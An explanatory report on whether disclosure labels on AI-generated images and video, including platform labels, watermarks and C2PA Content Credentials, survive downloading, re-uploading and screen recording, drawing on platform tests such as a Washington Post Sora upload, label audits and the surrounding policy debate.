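# Whether disclosure labels on synthetic media survive resharing and loss of context

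## How synthetic media is labelled and how a label can be lost

Synthetic media is images, video or audio that someone has generated or substantially altered with artificial intelligence. Much of it is harmless illustration, but it also includes deepfakes, which realistically show a person saying or doing something they never said or did. AI companies, social media platforms and lawmakers have mostly responded with disclosure labels, which are notices telling viewers that content is synthetic, whether they come from the creator, the AI tool or the platform.

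A disclosure label is attached to one post or stored in one file, but the content rarely stays there. People save it, crop it, write a new caption and share it again. Whether the label survives depends on where it was placed and how the copy was made.

In an invented example, a hobbyist asks a video generator for brown water pouring down the steps of her city's metro and gets a convincing ten-second clip. The generator puts a small logo in one corner, writes a record of the clip's origin into the file and adds a pattern to the frames that is too faint for viewers to notice. She posts the clip as a YouTube Short with the caption "AI video: our metro if the river rose two metres" and ticks the box for realistic AI content, so YouTube puts its own label over the clip.

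A stranger saves a copy, crops it to fill the screen, which cuts off the logo, and uploads it to TikTok with the caption "Metro right now, stay home". The hobbyist's caption and YouTube's label stay on the original page, which the TikTok audience never visits. TikTok may still label the new post if the record in the file is intact. Then someone else screen-records the TikTok post and sends it to a family chat, where people see rising water, a cousin's name and a warning not to go to work. Of the clip's five original signs of its origin, at most the faint pattern remains, and nobody in the chat has a tool that reads it.

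Synthetic media rarely reaches viewers unchanged, because it is edited, processed by platforms and republished, as Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of ways to establish where images and video came from. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption. Most of the techniques it covers apply at creation or consumption, while copying happens between the two.

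### The four places where a disclosure can sit

Public debate tends to use "AI watermarking" for several different mechanisms, a habit that Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) criticise in *AI Watermarking*, their study of US and EU policy documents. To work out which disclosures survive copying, it is more useful to distinguish them by location: in the post, in the picture, in the file or in the signal. The Partnership on AI's *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods* also distinguishes them by audience. Direct disclosure is meant for viewers, while indirect disclosure is meant for the companies and software that handle the content, which may or may not make the disclosure visible to viewers.

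The most familiar disclosures are in the post itself, such as "AI video" in the caption or a hashtag. A platform label is a disclosure that the service shows beside or over a post because the creator declared the content at upload or the platform recognised it. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, YouTube labels a video if its creator answers "Yes" to the disclosure question at upload. It may also label videos made with its own AI tools or whose files carry certain origin data, even if the creator has not disclosed anything. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all required creators to disclose realistic AI video in August 2026, while X offered a label but did not require it. Instagram's requirement did not cover still images.

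Anyone can read a disclosure in a post while it is in view. Since May 2026, YouTube has placed its label directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, but viewers have to open the description to see the label on animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content. TikTok accepts a hashtag as valid disclosure. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) objected in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* that creators can hide the hashtag in a long description that viewers must expand.

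A visible watermark is a logo or text in the picture itself. The generator usually adds it, but practice varies. OpenAI, for example, puts one on images from ChatGPT when the user asks for it in the prompt. Viewers can read the mark without a tool, and it stays visible without a platform having to pass it on. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes how people can remove a logo or paste one onto genuine footage, so viewers can't fully trust it. If the mark covers only a small part of the picture, an editor can also crop it out by accident.

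Provenance metadata is data in a media file that records how the file was made. Cameras and editing software write it, as do AI generators. The main industry standard is Content Credentials, maintained by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It attaches a signed record, called the manifest, to the file, and later tampering breaks the signature. Older kinds of metadata have no signature, so anyone can edit them without leaving a trace. People need software to read provenance metadata, so viewers learn of it only if a platform turns it into a label or they upload the file to a checking site. It can hold more detail than other kinds of disclosure, but Content Credentials contain only what somebody chose to include. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* stresses that they do not look for signs of AI or check facts.

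An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that people do not notice but a detector can find. Generators and some platforms add these watermarks. Young and colleagues classify them by who can check them: private watermarks can be checked only by a limited group, such as the company's own staff; restricted ones can also be checked by partners the owner selects; and public ones are open to anyone. TikTok (2025) chose a private watermark that "only we can read" for content made with its own AI tools. Keeping the watermark private makes it harder to remove, but it also prevents other services from using it to decide whether to label a TikTok clip reshared there.

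### How content gets from one post to the next

Resharing, or passing content on, can work in technically very different ways. A platform's own share button points back to the original post without creating a new file, and the creator's name and caption normally stay with the content. The label should stay too, but that depends on how the platform displays shared posts. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines advise platforms to make sure the label stays. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) presents this advice as applying to sharing on the same platform.

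Downloading a file and re-uploading it creates a new post with a new author. Only the file carries over from the old post, and software may have rewritten it. Platforms often strip metadata from uploads, sometimes for good reasons such as privacy, because the same fields can hold a photographer's location. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) describes how merely saving an AI video to his laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many services rely on.

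A screenshot or screen recording creates a new file from whatever is on the display, so it does not carry over the original's metadata. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) makes this point about screenshots. But a recording can capture things that a download would miss. YouTube's label on a Short is part of the app's display, so it would normally be absent from the video file, although a recording of the whole screen may include it. Cropping the recording to the picture may remove the caption and keep the label, or remove both.

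| | Share button | Download and re-upload | Screenshot or screen recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption or platform label (in the post) | Normally stays, if the platform shows it on shared posts | Stays behind; the new poster or platform must add one again | Stays behind, unless it was on screen and inside the frame |
| Visible watermark (in the picture) | Stays | Stays, unless someone crops, covers or erases it | Stays, if inside the frame |
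| Provenance metadata (in the file) | No new file, so no new loss | Often lost to platforms, editing tools or file conversion | Lost; the device writes a new file |
| Invisible watermark (in the signal) | Stays | Often stays; compression, cropping and editing can weaken it | May stay, in weaker form |

Jia and colleagues define the durability of a signal as the probability that a checker can still recover it after the changes likely along a given route, provided the checker could recover it before, or D = P(recoverable after | recoverable before). Durability therefore depends on both the signal and the route. The same invisible watermark might score close to 1 when a file is reshared with the share button, and much lower in a cropped screen recording that has passed through three chat groups.

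### When the context changes

Decontextualization is the loss or replacement of the caption, source or setting that told viewers what the content was. The family in the example went wrong partly because the marks had gone, and partly because a stranger had replaced the hobbyist's caption, which presented the clip as a thought experiment about a flood, with "Metro right now", which presented it as news. He could have done that without changing the file. The manifest would then have remained valid and still recorded that the video came from an AI generator, while people reading the new caption believed the flood was real.

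Stanusch and colleagues found a similar real case. A YouTube channel that specialises in AI-made explosions published a Short of a nuclear-looking blast and disclosed that it was AI-made in the description, the hashtags and a YouTube label. Other people later reshared the clip on several platforms, including TikTok, as real footage from Iran. The TikTok version that the researchers documented carried no disclosure.

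Genuine recordings can also lose their context, and provenance tools offer little protection against this because an accurate record of a file's origin does not show whether its caption is true. OpenAI warns users of its checking tool that a positive result does not confirm that the content appears in its correct context. Losing context is especially problematic when the setting was the only disclosure. A joke on a well-known satire account may need no label there, so it may have none when someone reshares it elsewhere.

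### From adding a label to using it

For a disclosure to change what a viewer thinks, someone must add it, the copy must keep it, and the next platform must read it and show a label. The viewer must then notice the label, believe it, and use it in judging what the content shows. As an illustration, if 90% of the disclosures that reached each of these seven steps got past it, about 48% would get through all seven.

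Synthetic media may lack a label from the start. Its creator may not declare it, and NIST points out that people who run a generator's code on their own machines can often switch off watermarking. Even when a mark survives, a platform detects it only if it checks for that kind of mark. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identifies nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, that say they check uploads for marks added during generation. X had named no detection method when Rijsbosch and colleagues examined its policies in August 2026.

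The main appeal of a visible watermark is that it works without a platform having to read it. When media has lost every mark, a platform can still label it by running a classifier, which is software that estimates from the content alone whether AI produced it. Pinterest uses classifiers to catch images without obvious markers. The estimate can be wrong, so a platform that relies on it may label a genuine photograph as AI-generated.

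A viewer can easily fail to notice a label, believe it or use it. A person scrolling quickly can look at a label without taking it in. Another may read it and assume that the platform has made a mistake, or that "AI" refers to a colour filter. Someone who accepts that the metro video is fake may still come away thinking that the metro floods easily. Psychologists call this last failure the continued influence effect, the tendency of information to keep shaping judgement after people learn it is false.

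Each of the following cases concerns one or more of these links. An upload of a single AI video to eight platforms tests keeping, reading and showing, and audits of social media feeds measure how often a label appears after those steps. Attempts to remove logos and invisible watermarks test only keeping. The repost of a parody of Kamala Harris concerns a disclosure that was in the original post. Noticing, believing and using are tested in psychological experiments, in which researchers can show viewers the label directly. The laws on resharing mostly concern the links that companies control.

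## One Sora video posted to eight platforms

*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports a Washington Post test of what happens to a video's record of origin when it is posted to social media. In October 2025 the newspaper made a short video with Sora, the video app that OpenAI had just released, and confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials, which named Sora and included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". The newspaper then posted the video to YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and X, using the default settings for a new post each time.

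All eight platforms removed the credentials from the posted copy. Seven gave viewers no sign that the video was synthetic. YouTube put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, which viewers see only if they open it, and did not mention AI.

YouTube's software evidently recognised the clip, presumably by reading its manifest, but the platform still deleted the manifest. A platform that does this can inform its own viewers, but anyone who downloads the clip there and uploads it elsewhere passes on a file without that record. For resharing, the deletion therefore matters more than the missing labels.

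The test is weak evidence about labelling because it used only one clip from one generator. Platforms do label some AI posts, and in a larger test that autumn Indicator found correct labels on about a third of 516. The deletion is harder to attribute to chance because it happened on every platform.

Several of these companies had promised something better.

| Platform | Tie to C2PA in October 2025 | Earlier promise |
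|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Owner Google on the steering committee | General pledge by Google to develop systems that tell users when content is AI-generated |
| Facebook, Instagram | Owner Meta on the steering committee | In 2024, to label AI images using Content Credentials; nothing on video |
| LinkedIn | Owner Microsoft on the steering committee | In 2024, to label AI video using Content Credentials |
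| TikTok | General member | In 2024, to label AI video using Content Credentials |
| Pinterest | None reported | In April 2025, to label AI images using Content Credentials; nothing on video |
| X | A member as Twitter, until Elon Musk bought it | None reported |
| Snapchat | None apparent | None reported |

Only LinkedIn and TikTok had specifically promised to do what the test looked for. LinkedIn declined to comment on the record and TikTok did not reply. Google told The Washington Post that "adoption will take time". C2PA's conformance programme assesses individual products, so a member company can help steer the standard while its own platform discards the credentials that other companies attach. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026.

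### How a manifest is tied to a file

The software that makes a video also makes its manifest. For a Sora clip, OpenAI's software writes a set of short statements, called assertions in the standard, such as that a generative model created the video. It also runs the video's bytes through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash.

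The software then lists the hash of the video and the hashes of the assertions in a summary called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key that only OpenAI holds. It adds a certificate from an outside authority confirming that the matching public key belongs to OpenAI. The assertions, claim, signature and certificate make up the manifest, which the software writes into the video file. The video's hash has to skip the manifest's part of the file, since a manifest can't contain its own hash.

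Let M be the video, H the hash function and C the claim, which contains h = H(M). Someone who later receives a video M′ with this manifest can run two checks:

1. The signature on C is valid under OpenAI's public key, so nobody has rewritten the claim since OpenAI signed it.
2. H(M′) = h, so the claim belongs to this video and not to some other one.

The second check fails easily because platforms typically re-encode uploaded videos at several sizes and compression levels so that phones on slow connections can play them. Each version looks much the same to a viewer but consists of different bytes, so H(M′) no longer equals h, even though nobody has tampered with the video. If the re-encoding software copies the old manifest into the new file, a checker will report a mismatch. If it copies only the picture and sound, the manifest is lost.

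The mismatch does occur in practice, though the numbers are tiny. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps a running count on its page *C2PA content credentials*. By July 2026 it had found 15 images with a manifest. Of these, 13 passed every check, one had an expired certificate and one no longer matched its hash. IPTC says a hash mismatch usually happens because a delivery network (a company whose servers pass files on to readers) has re-encoded the image.

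A video can keep its record when it is re-encoded. Software that supports the standard can sign a second manifest for the new version, which notes the change and refers to the original manifest. But the platform then has to become a signer itself and sign every size it produces. IPTC's FAQ on Content Credentials (2026) gives publishers the same advice about websites that generate several versions of each picture.

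### Altering the record and deleting it

Suppose someone wants to pass off the Sora clip as real. If they edit the "Created using Generative AI" assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they then update the claim to match, the signature fails, and they can't produce a new signature from OpenAI without its key. A careful checker will therefore notice either change.

It is much easier for him to delete the whole manifest. That leaves an ordinary video file, like the ones most phones produce, with no sign that it ever had a manifest. The signature protects people from a false record, so it doesn't help anyone who receives the file without a manifest. C2PA acknowledges in its security documentation that it "does not offer any protection against the complete removal" of manifests.

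A missing manifest is evidence that a video is synthetic only to the extent that synthetic videos are more likely than genuine ones to lack a manifest. On a platform that deletes every manifest, all videos lack one, so a viewer can't use its absence to judge whether a video is synthetic.

On the open web the hint is little better, because so few files have a manifest. IPTC counted 15 images with manifests among 6,845 (0.22%) in a crawl that covers news sites such as The Kathmandu Post, and four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. A manifest can still be very informative when present, as with the six of the 15 that OpenAI had signed.

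A clip may lose its credentials before it reaches any platform. In a quick test in early 2026, a reporter for the technology site The Decoder found that a Sora video kept its credentials when downloaded with the app's button but lost them when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as". The browser likely saved the copy made for playback, not the signed original. Most people who save a video this way are not trying to hide anything, and nothing warns them that the credentials are gone. The reporter also asked ChatGPT about a video whose credentials were intact, and it wrongly answered that the video had none.

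Some synthetic videos never have a provenance record. According to The Washington Post, the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible logo.

### Why platforms delete metadata

None of the companies told the newspaper why they had removed the credentials, but social media sites were removing metadata before generative AI. In 2016, IPTC tested 15 sites to see whether they kept the captions, copyright notices and names that photographers store in their files. Ten removed at least some of this metadata from images that users downloaded. In some cases the data survived when the image kept its original size but was lost when the site rescaled it. Michael Steidl, then IPTC's managing director, thought the sites' quality-control staff might not know that their software was doing this.

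That explanation still fits much of what happens. Engineers build a processing system to produce a small, playable file, and the system discards whatever it has no instruction to keep, so a record of AI use can be lost without anyone deciding to delete it.

File size gives platforms a reason to leave such systems as they are, though a stronger one for pictures than for video. A 100-kilobyte manifest, a figure chosen only for illustration, would add 2% to a five-megabyte clip but triple the size of a 50-kilobyte preview image, and a large platform sends out enormous numbers of those images.

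Privacy is the most serious reason. Cameras store location data, and a manifest can also hold details about the person who made the file. The human rights group WITNESS has described a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker wants to anonymously give investigative reporters footage of wrongdoing at a company. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells the scenario to show that rules meant for AI content can expose people who have not used AI. A platform that strips all metadata helps protect her.

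The standard allows people to redact sensitive fields and keep the rest, so a platform could in principle delete a name and leave the statement that AI made the picture. But IPTC, which promotes Content Credentials, says many tools do not yet support redaction well. Until they do, it recommends that news publishers strip all C2PA metadata from incoming material and attach a new manifest containing only what they are willing to vouch for. If the material is synthetic, the record of that survives only if the publisher includes it in the new manifest.

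### Finding a lost manifest again

The proposed fix is to keep a copy of the manifest outside the file, so the record survives if the file loses its own. When the generator signs a video, it also stores the manifest in an online database. It links the two by hiding an identifier in the picture as an invisible watermark or by computing a fingerprint, a number that describes how the picture looks. If someone later finds a copy without a manifest, software can read the identifier or recompute the fingerprint and fetch the stored record. C2PA calls these links soft bindings, while the hash is a hard binding. Guidance published in January 2025 by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and partner agencies calls the combination of signed metadata, watermark and fingerprint Durable Content Credentials.

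Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint should change only slightly when the picture changes slightly, so a recompressed or lightly cropped copy still has a fingerprint close to the original's. The software therefore looks for a near match, and someone has to decide how close counts as a match.

Suppose a system gives each picture a 64-bit fingerprint and accepts a match if at most 8 bits differ. If the bits of unrelated pictures behave like coin tosses, two such pictures will match about 2.8 times in ten billion. A search through a database of a billion manifests will therefore return 0.28 false matches on average. Longer fingerprints reduce false matches. A stricter limit does too, but it misses more copies that someone has cropped or recoloured.

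IPTC says that soft bindings can survive cropping, rotation, colour changes and screenshots, but that all current algorithms produce both false matches and misses. It suggests storing a small image of the original so that a person can confirm a match by eye. Most companies keep their watermarking algorithms secret to make the marks harder to remove. Adobe has published one, TrustMark, which can therefore guard only against accidental loss. Because many secret systems are in use, the standard requires a checker to query every watermarking service on an approved list. A proposed shortcut, a simple open watermark that points to the right service, was not yet a formal part of the specification in July 2026.

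The watermark and the manifest can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates images with a valid manifest that attributes them to a human and a watermark in the pixels that identifies them as AI-generated. Both checks pass because neither uses the other's result. A platform that reads only the manifest would present such an image as human work.

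By late 2026, companies had made much more progress in attaching credentials than in preserving them. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all embed credentials in AI-generated content, and the video generator Kling began doing so in November. Google's Gemini also adds SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to its images, and IPTC counts Gemini as an example of combining the two methods. OpenAI has announced that it will use SynthID too. The watermark helps recover a lost manifest only if it leads to a stored copy that outsiders can access.

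TikTok checks uploads for manifests, and X began to label AI content in January 2026. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials, and clicking it shows which tool made the picture and who signed it. But the displayed image no longer contains the manifest, so a user who saves it can't check the credentials independently or carry them to another site. In 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues still found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube commonly stripped such signals after upload. Delivery networks such as Cloudflare can now preserve manifests if a publisher turns on the option. New European and Californian rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026 according to the newsletter AI Frontiers, should add to the pressure on platforms.

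### RAND's objection and the answers to it

Four months before the Sora test, three researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, described how deletion could also help discredit genuine recordings. In *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security* (June 2025), Alicia Revitsky Locker, Chad Heitzenrater and Todd Helmus considered a politician caught on camera, who could have someone strip the valid manifest from the footage, circulate the stripped copy and call it a fabrication. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that real wrongdoers get from the existence of fakes, and a provenance standard might increase it.

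The argument works only if viewers expect genuine footage to carry a manifest. Hardly anyone does now, when about one in 450 images on the sites IPTC crawls has one. But IPTC, which advocates the standard, hopes that the absence of C2PA metadata will eventually be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing metadata could lower trust in honest material. If viewers come to expect manifests while platforms keep deleting them, RAND's politician will have a much more believable excuse.

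IPTC's answers address the same weakness, though they do not mention RAND. IPTC writes that C2PA metadata is "removable by design" because many tools have legitimate reasons to remove it and forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and users' control over their files. Its remedy is soft bindings, which have the limits described above. In the politician's case, a simpler remedy is for whoever filmed him to publish the signed original. That works if the person still has the file and can safely come forward, which the anonymous filmmaker cannot do.

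C2PA describes its aims modestly. Its white paper (C2PA, 2025) presents the standard as a set of techniques for "global, opt-in, adoption", and its definition of provenance covers only the history of a piece of content. Andrew Jenks, the coalition's executive chair, responded to the Sora test by saying that users must have access to information about how content was made, and that the industry had to keep developing its approach. Neither the white paper nor Jenks really disputes that manifests disappear. RAND's complaint about overpromising applies less to C2PA than to companies that told the public the problem was under control, as OpenAI did when it called the credentials an "industry standard signature" on a page about launching Sora responsibly.

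There is also a dispute over how far to trust the manifests that survive. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) concluded from a security analysis that the C2PA specifications do not achieve their claimed security goals and that nobody should yet rely on them where the stakes are high. IPTC replies to such worries that recent versions have fixed the early faults, for example by requiring secure timestamps, and that NIST and the intelligence agencies of five countries have reviewed the technology. But the documents it links to, NIST's general overview of techniques and the agencies' guidance sheet, are not security audits of the specification.

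Later in 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan described how to alter a file that already has a trusted timestamp without breaking its signature. He had shown in August that someone who takes control of an Android phone's operating system can make the phone sign fabricated pictures as camera originals. Google accepted that finding and classed the problem as infeasible to fix.

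## How much AI content carries a label on social media

The Washington Post's test followed one clip. Label coverage is the share of synthetic posts that carry a disclosure label where viewers see them, and estimating it takes many more posts. Researchers have gathered them in two ways. Some run posting tests, in which they generate synthetic media, upload it and count the labels that platforms add. Others sample posts that the public has published, work out which are synthetic and check those for labels. Posting tests are easier to interpret because the testers know what is synthetic, but samples of public posts are closer to what people see.

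### Posting tests

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran its first audit in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool.

Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Poor coordination between companies is hard to accept as an excuse, since the same firm applied the mark and ran the platform. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling would improve over time. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally. In those cases the mark survives until the platform's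 software reads it, but viewers see no label.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, partly because Google attached Content Credentials more consistently. But the best two platforms, LinkedIn and Pinterest, still labelled only 67% of the items. Labelling depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used for the upload.

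IPTC traced much of this to a mismatch in metadata. All three generators described their output using IPTC's Digital Source Type, a list of standard terms for how a picture or video was made, but they put the term in different places. OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA manifest, though they followed different versions of the specification and Google's entries were more complex. Meta AI put it in the ordinary metadata fields that photographers have long used for captions and credits. A platform that checked only one of these places missed terms stored in the other.

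| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All OpenAI and Google content | Meta AI content |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta AI content | Google content |
| YouTube | About half | All OpenAI content and, to judge by the total, some of Google's | Meta AI content |
| TikTok | About a third | Some OpenAI or Google content, to judge by the total | Meta AI content |
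| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some Meta AI images | Apparently all OpenAI and Google images |

Each of the two 67% scores is closer to two perfect results and one complete failure than to a moderately good performance across the whole test. If each company's tools supplied about a third of the files, a platform that recognised two of the three generators would score about 67%. The score therefore depends heavily on which generators the tester chose. LinkedIn would have scored 100% on a test with only OpenAI files and zero on a test with only Meta files.

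IPTC recommends that generators write the term in both the older fields and the manifest. It has an interest in this advice because it maintains those fields and the vocabulary, but the advice follows from the results. LinkedIn ignored the older fields and would probably have recognised Meta's images if they had also carried a manifest.

IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow and lack only the will. That seems right about Meta. It sits on C2PA's steering committee, but apparently neither attached Content Credentials to its own generator's output nor read them on Instagram. The criticism seems less fair to Pinterest, which already looked in both places but had trouble with Google's more complicated manifests.

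### Samples of posts already in circulation

The broadest sample of real posts comes from SIMODS, a project that measures disinformation on six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback, a science-education non-profit, led the project with three fact-checking organisations and researchers from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. Its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports the results for October 2025.

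The fact-checkers drew up about 100 search terms in each language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "Zelensky", and the rest often or mostly turn up in misleading posts, such as "climate scam". The resulting collection held about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views. After a language model filtered out irrelevant posts, the researchers sampled 500 posts per platform and country, 12,000 in all. They weighted the sample by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000.

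Fact-checkers then judged which posts made false or misleading claims that could cause public harm. They recorded whether each of these posts contained AI-generated images or video, and whether the platform or the creator had clearly labelled it as AI-generated. Only 16.5% of those with AI-generated images or video carried a visible label. Because of the weighting, this approximates the chance that a person who saw such a post saw a labelled one.

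Synthetic material made up 24% of the false posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and 0% on LinkedIn. More than half of the synthetic material on TikTok and YouTube was about health. One YouTube video featured "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an invented doctor who claimed that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views and no AI label, and its channel earned money from videos of the same character.

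Science Feedback also gives label figures by platform, with 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero elsewhere. Both the full study and a shorter summary, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, present these as rates within each platform, which can't be right because the overall rate of 16.5% can't be higher than the rate on every platform. The three figures add up to 16.7%, so they are almost certainly shares of all AI-generated posts across the platforms. For example, 15 labelled posts on TikTok, two on Facebook and one on YouTube, out of 109 AI-generated posts, would reproduce all of the published percentages.

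The study's other numbers allow a rough estimate of the real rates. If the six platforms contributed similar numbers of relevant posts, TikTok supplied about 60% of the AI-generated falsehoods, and its label rate was about 14/60, or 23%. The same calculation gives about 17% for Facebook and 4% for YouTube. These estimates rest on a handful of labelled posts, too few to rank TikTok against Facebook reliably. YouTube's low rate is easier to believe because the platform then placed its label in the video description, where a fact-checker looking for a clear label might well not count it.

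Two biases affect the 16.5% figure in opposite directions. The fact-checkers identified synthetic images by eye, so they were more likely to miss convincing fakes that had no label, which inflates the figure. But the study counted labels only on false posts, and people who set out to deceive have a reason not to disclose. Label coverage of synthetic media in general may therefore be higher.

In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues, of the non-profit AI Forensics, searched TikTok and Instagram from Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #pope and their translations, and examined the top 30 results of each search. Two people judged whether each post contained synthetic images, without seeing its labels or hashtags. About a quarter of the TikTok results did. Of these, 58% had no label or other disclosure on 16 June and 41% had none on 26 June.

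That difference over ten days is probably noise, because the samples were small and the results varied widely by country. On 26 June, TikTok's official label appeared on 62% of the AI videos in the Spanish results and 6% of those in the Polish ones. A firmer pattern was that creators disclosed 53% of videos made entirely with AI but only 17% of those mixing AI with ordinary footage. On Instagram the researchers found just 13 synthetic posts, three of them labelled. Those labels did not appear in the web version of Instagram, and in the app users often needed an extra tap to see them.

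Later that summer, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) studied 354 TikTok accounts that post AI content in bulk. They found the accounts by setting up a new TikTok profile, liking AI videos, watching them to the end and skipping everything else. The accounts had published 43,798 posts, and 55% of the AI content carried neither a label nor a disclosure in the caption. Only 10% of the creators labelled consistently, while 29.6% never did. The sample shows how mass producers of AI videos behave but doesn't represent all of TikTok, since recommendations quickly narrow to what a profile watches and the researchers ran theirs from Italy.

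In both AI Forensics studies, almost all the labels on TikTok came from creators who chose to disclose. In June, TikTok itself had added only one of the labels that the researchers found. In the study of bulk accounts, TikTok's own label appeared on 1.38% of posts, and a further 0.7% had a hidden marker indicating that TikTok's system had wrongly classed them as not made with AI.

Platforms publish figures that sound more impressive. TikTok has announced that it hosts 1.3 billion labelled AI videos, and Meta releases counts of posts carrying its "AI info" label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* explains that its count includes a labelled post only if the label appeared on somebody's screen or somebody interacted with it, which is a sensible way to count labels that could have informed someone. But neither company's total can show what share of synthetic posts are labelled without an estimate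 of how many are not, which outsiders have been trying to supply.

### Why the two counts differ

For a platform that relies on disclosures and marks in the file, coverage can be written as

L = d + (1 − d) × m × r

where d is the share of synthetic posts whose poster discloses them, m is the share of the remaining posts whose file still contains a mark, and r is the share of those marks that the platform reads and turns into a visible label. A classifier that recognises unmarked content would add a further term.

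Indicator's audits essentially measure r. The testers left the labelling to the platform, so d was zero. They uploaded fresh files from well-known companies' generators, so m was as high as it is ever likely to be. Because these conditions favour the platform, a low score is strong evidence that its labelling works poorly, but a high score would show only that the platform reads the marks it receives.

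Some synthetic posts never had metadata marking them as AI-generated, and others are copies that have lost it. Suppose that posters disclose 45% of synthetic posts, that 5% of the remaining files still contain the metadata, and that the platform labels a third of those files. The 5% is invented, but the other two figures are close to what researchers found on TikTok. Under these assumptions, 45.9% of synthetic posts would carry a label. If the platform detected all the remaining metadata, that share would rise only to 47.8%. If half of the undisclosed files still contained metadata, detecting all of it would raise the share to 72.5%. Better detection is worthwhile, but it can do little for files that have already lost their metadata.

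TikTok can look very different across studies because some count creators' own disclosures and others count only the labels the platform adds. Most of the labels that Stanusch and colleagues found were creators' disclosures. Indicator excluded these from its test and found in October 2025 that TikTok labelled only content from its in-app tool, which fits the 1.38% figure well. By March 2026, TikTok was labelling about a third of Indicator's uploads. A new sample of TikTok posts would probably show more platform labels, though how many more depends mostly on the condition of the files.

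Copying also lowers d. A creator knows that her video is synthetic, but a stranger who downloads and reposts it may not, and so can't disclose it. A re-upload can therefore lose both the mark in the file and the person who knew the video was synthetic. Rules that rely on posters to declare AI use work best for the original post.

Neither sort of study follows an item from one post to the next, so neither shows how much coverage falls with each repost. Measuring that would mean starting with labelled originals, finding their copies (perhaps by fingerprint search) and recording whether each copy still had a label and who had added it. The rate matters because losses compound. If half of labelled items lost their label at each re-upload and none regained one, only one in eight would have a label after three rounds.

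These studies trace only one case of disclosure being lost in resharing, an AI-generated explosion that reappeared on TikTok as footage from Iran. Stanusch and colleagues chose it as a troubling example, so it shows that such loss happens but not how often. The first SIMODS report included an indicator of how disinformation moves between platforms, but Science Feedback replaced it in the second report with the measure of AI-generated falsehoods.

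TikTok's share button normally keeps a post's label, and Stanusch and colleagues found that users used it to share synthetic posts about 1.15 times as often as other posts.

The studies also leave out genuine posts that are mistakenly labelled as AI. A platform that labelled everything would get a perfect score on a test that posts only synthetic media. This omission matters more as platforms move from reading marks to guessing from the content, as YouTube has begun to do.

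### What the platforms changed in 2026

These counts all predate the changes platforms made from May 2026 onwards. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced that the company would begin using "new internal signals" that month to recognise AI content. If a creator does not say whether a video uses AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic AI use, YouTube now adds the label itself. This could help label copies that arrive without metadata, but the company did not explain what the signals are or how often they are wrong.

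Creators who think YouTube has mislabeled a video can change its disclosure status themselves, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or its C2PA metadata records that it is fully AI-generated. This is a reasonable way to protect people whose genuine videos are wrongly labeled, but it also lets reposters remove the label from an AI-generated video if their copy has lost that metadata. YouTube said that a label alone does not affect recommendations or a video's eligibility to earn money, which removes one reason for creators to avoid it.

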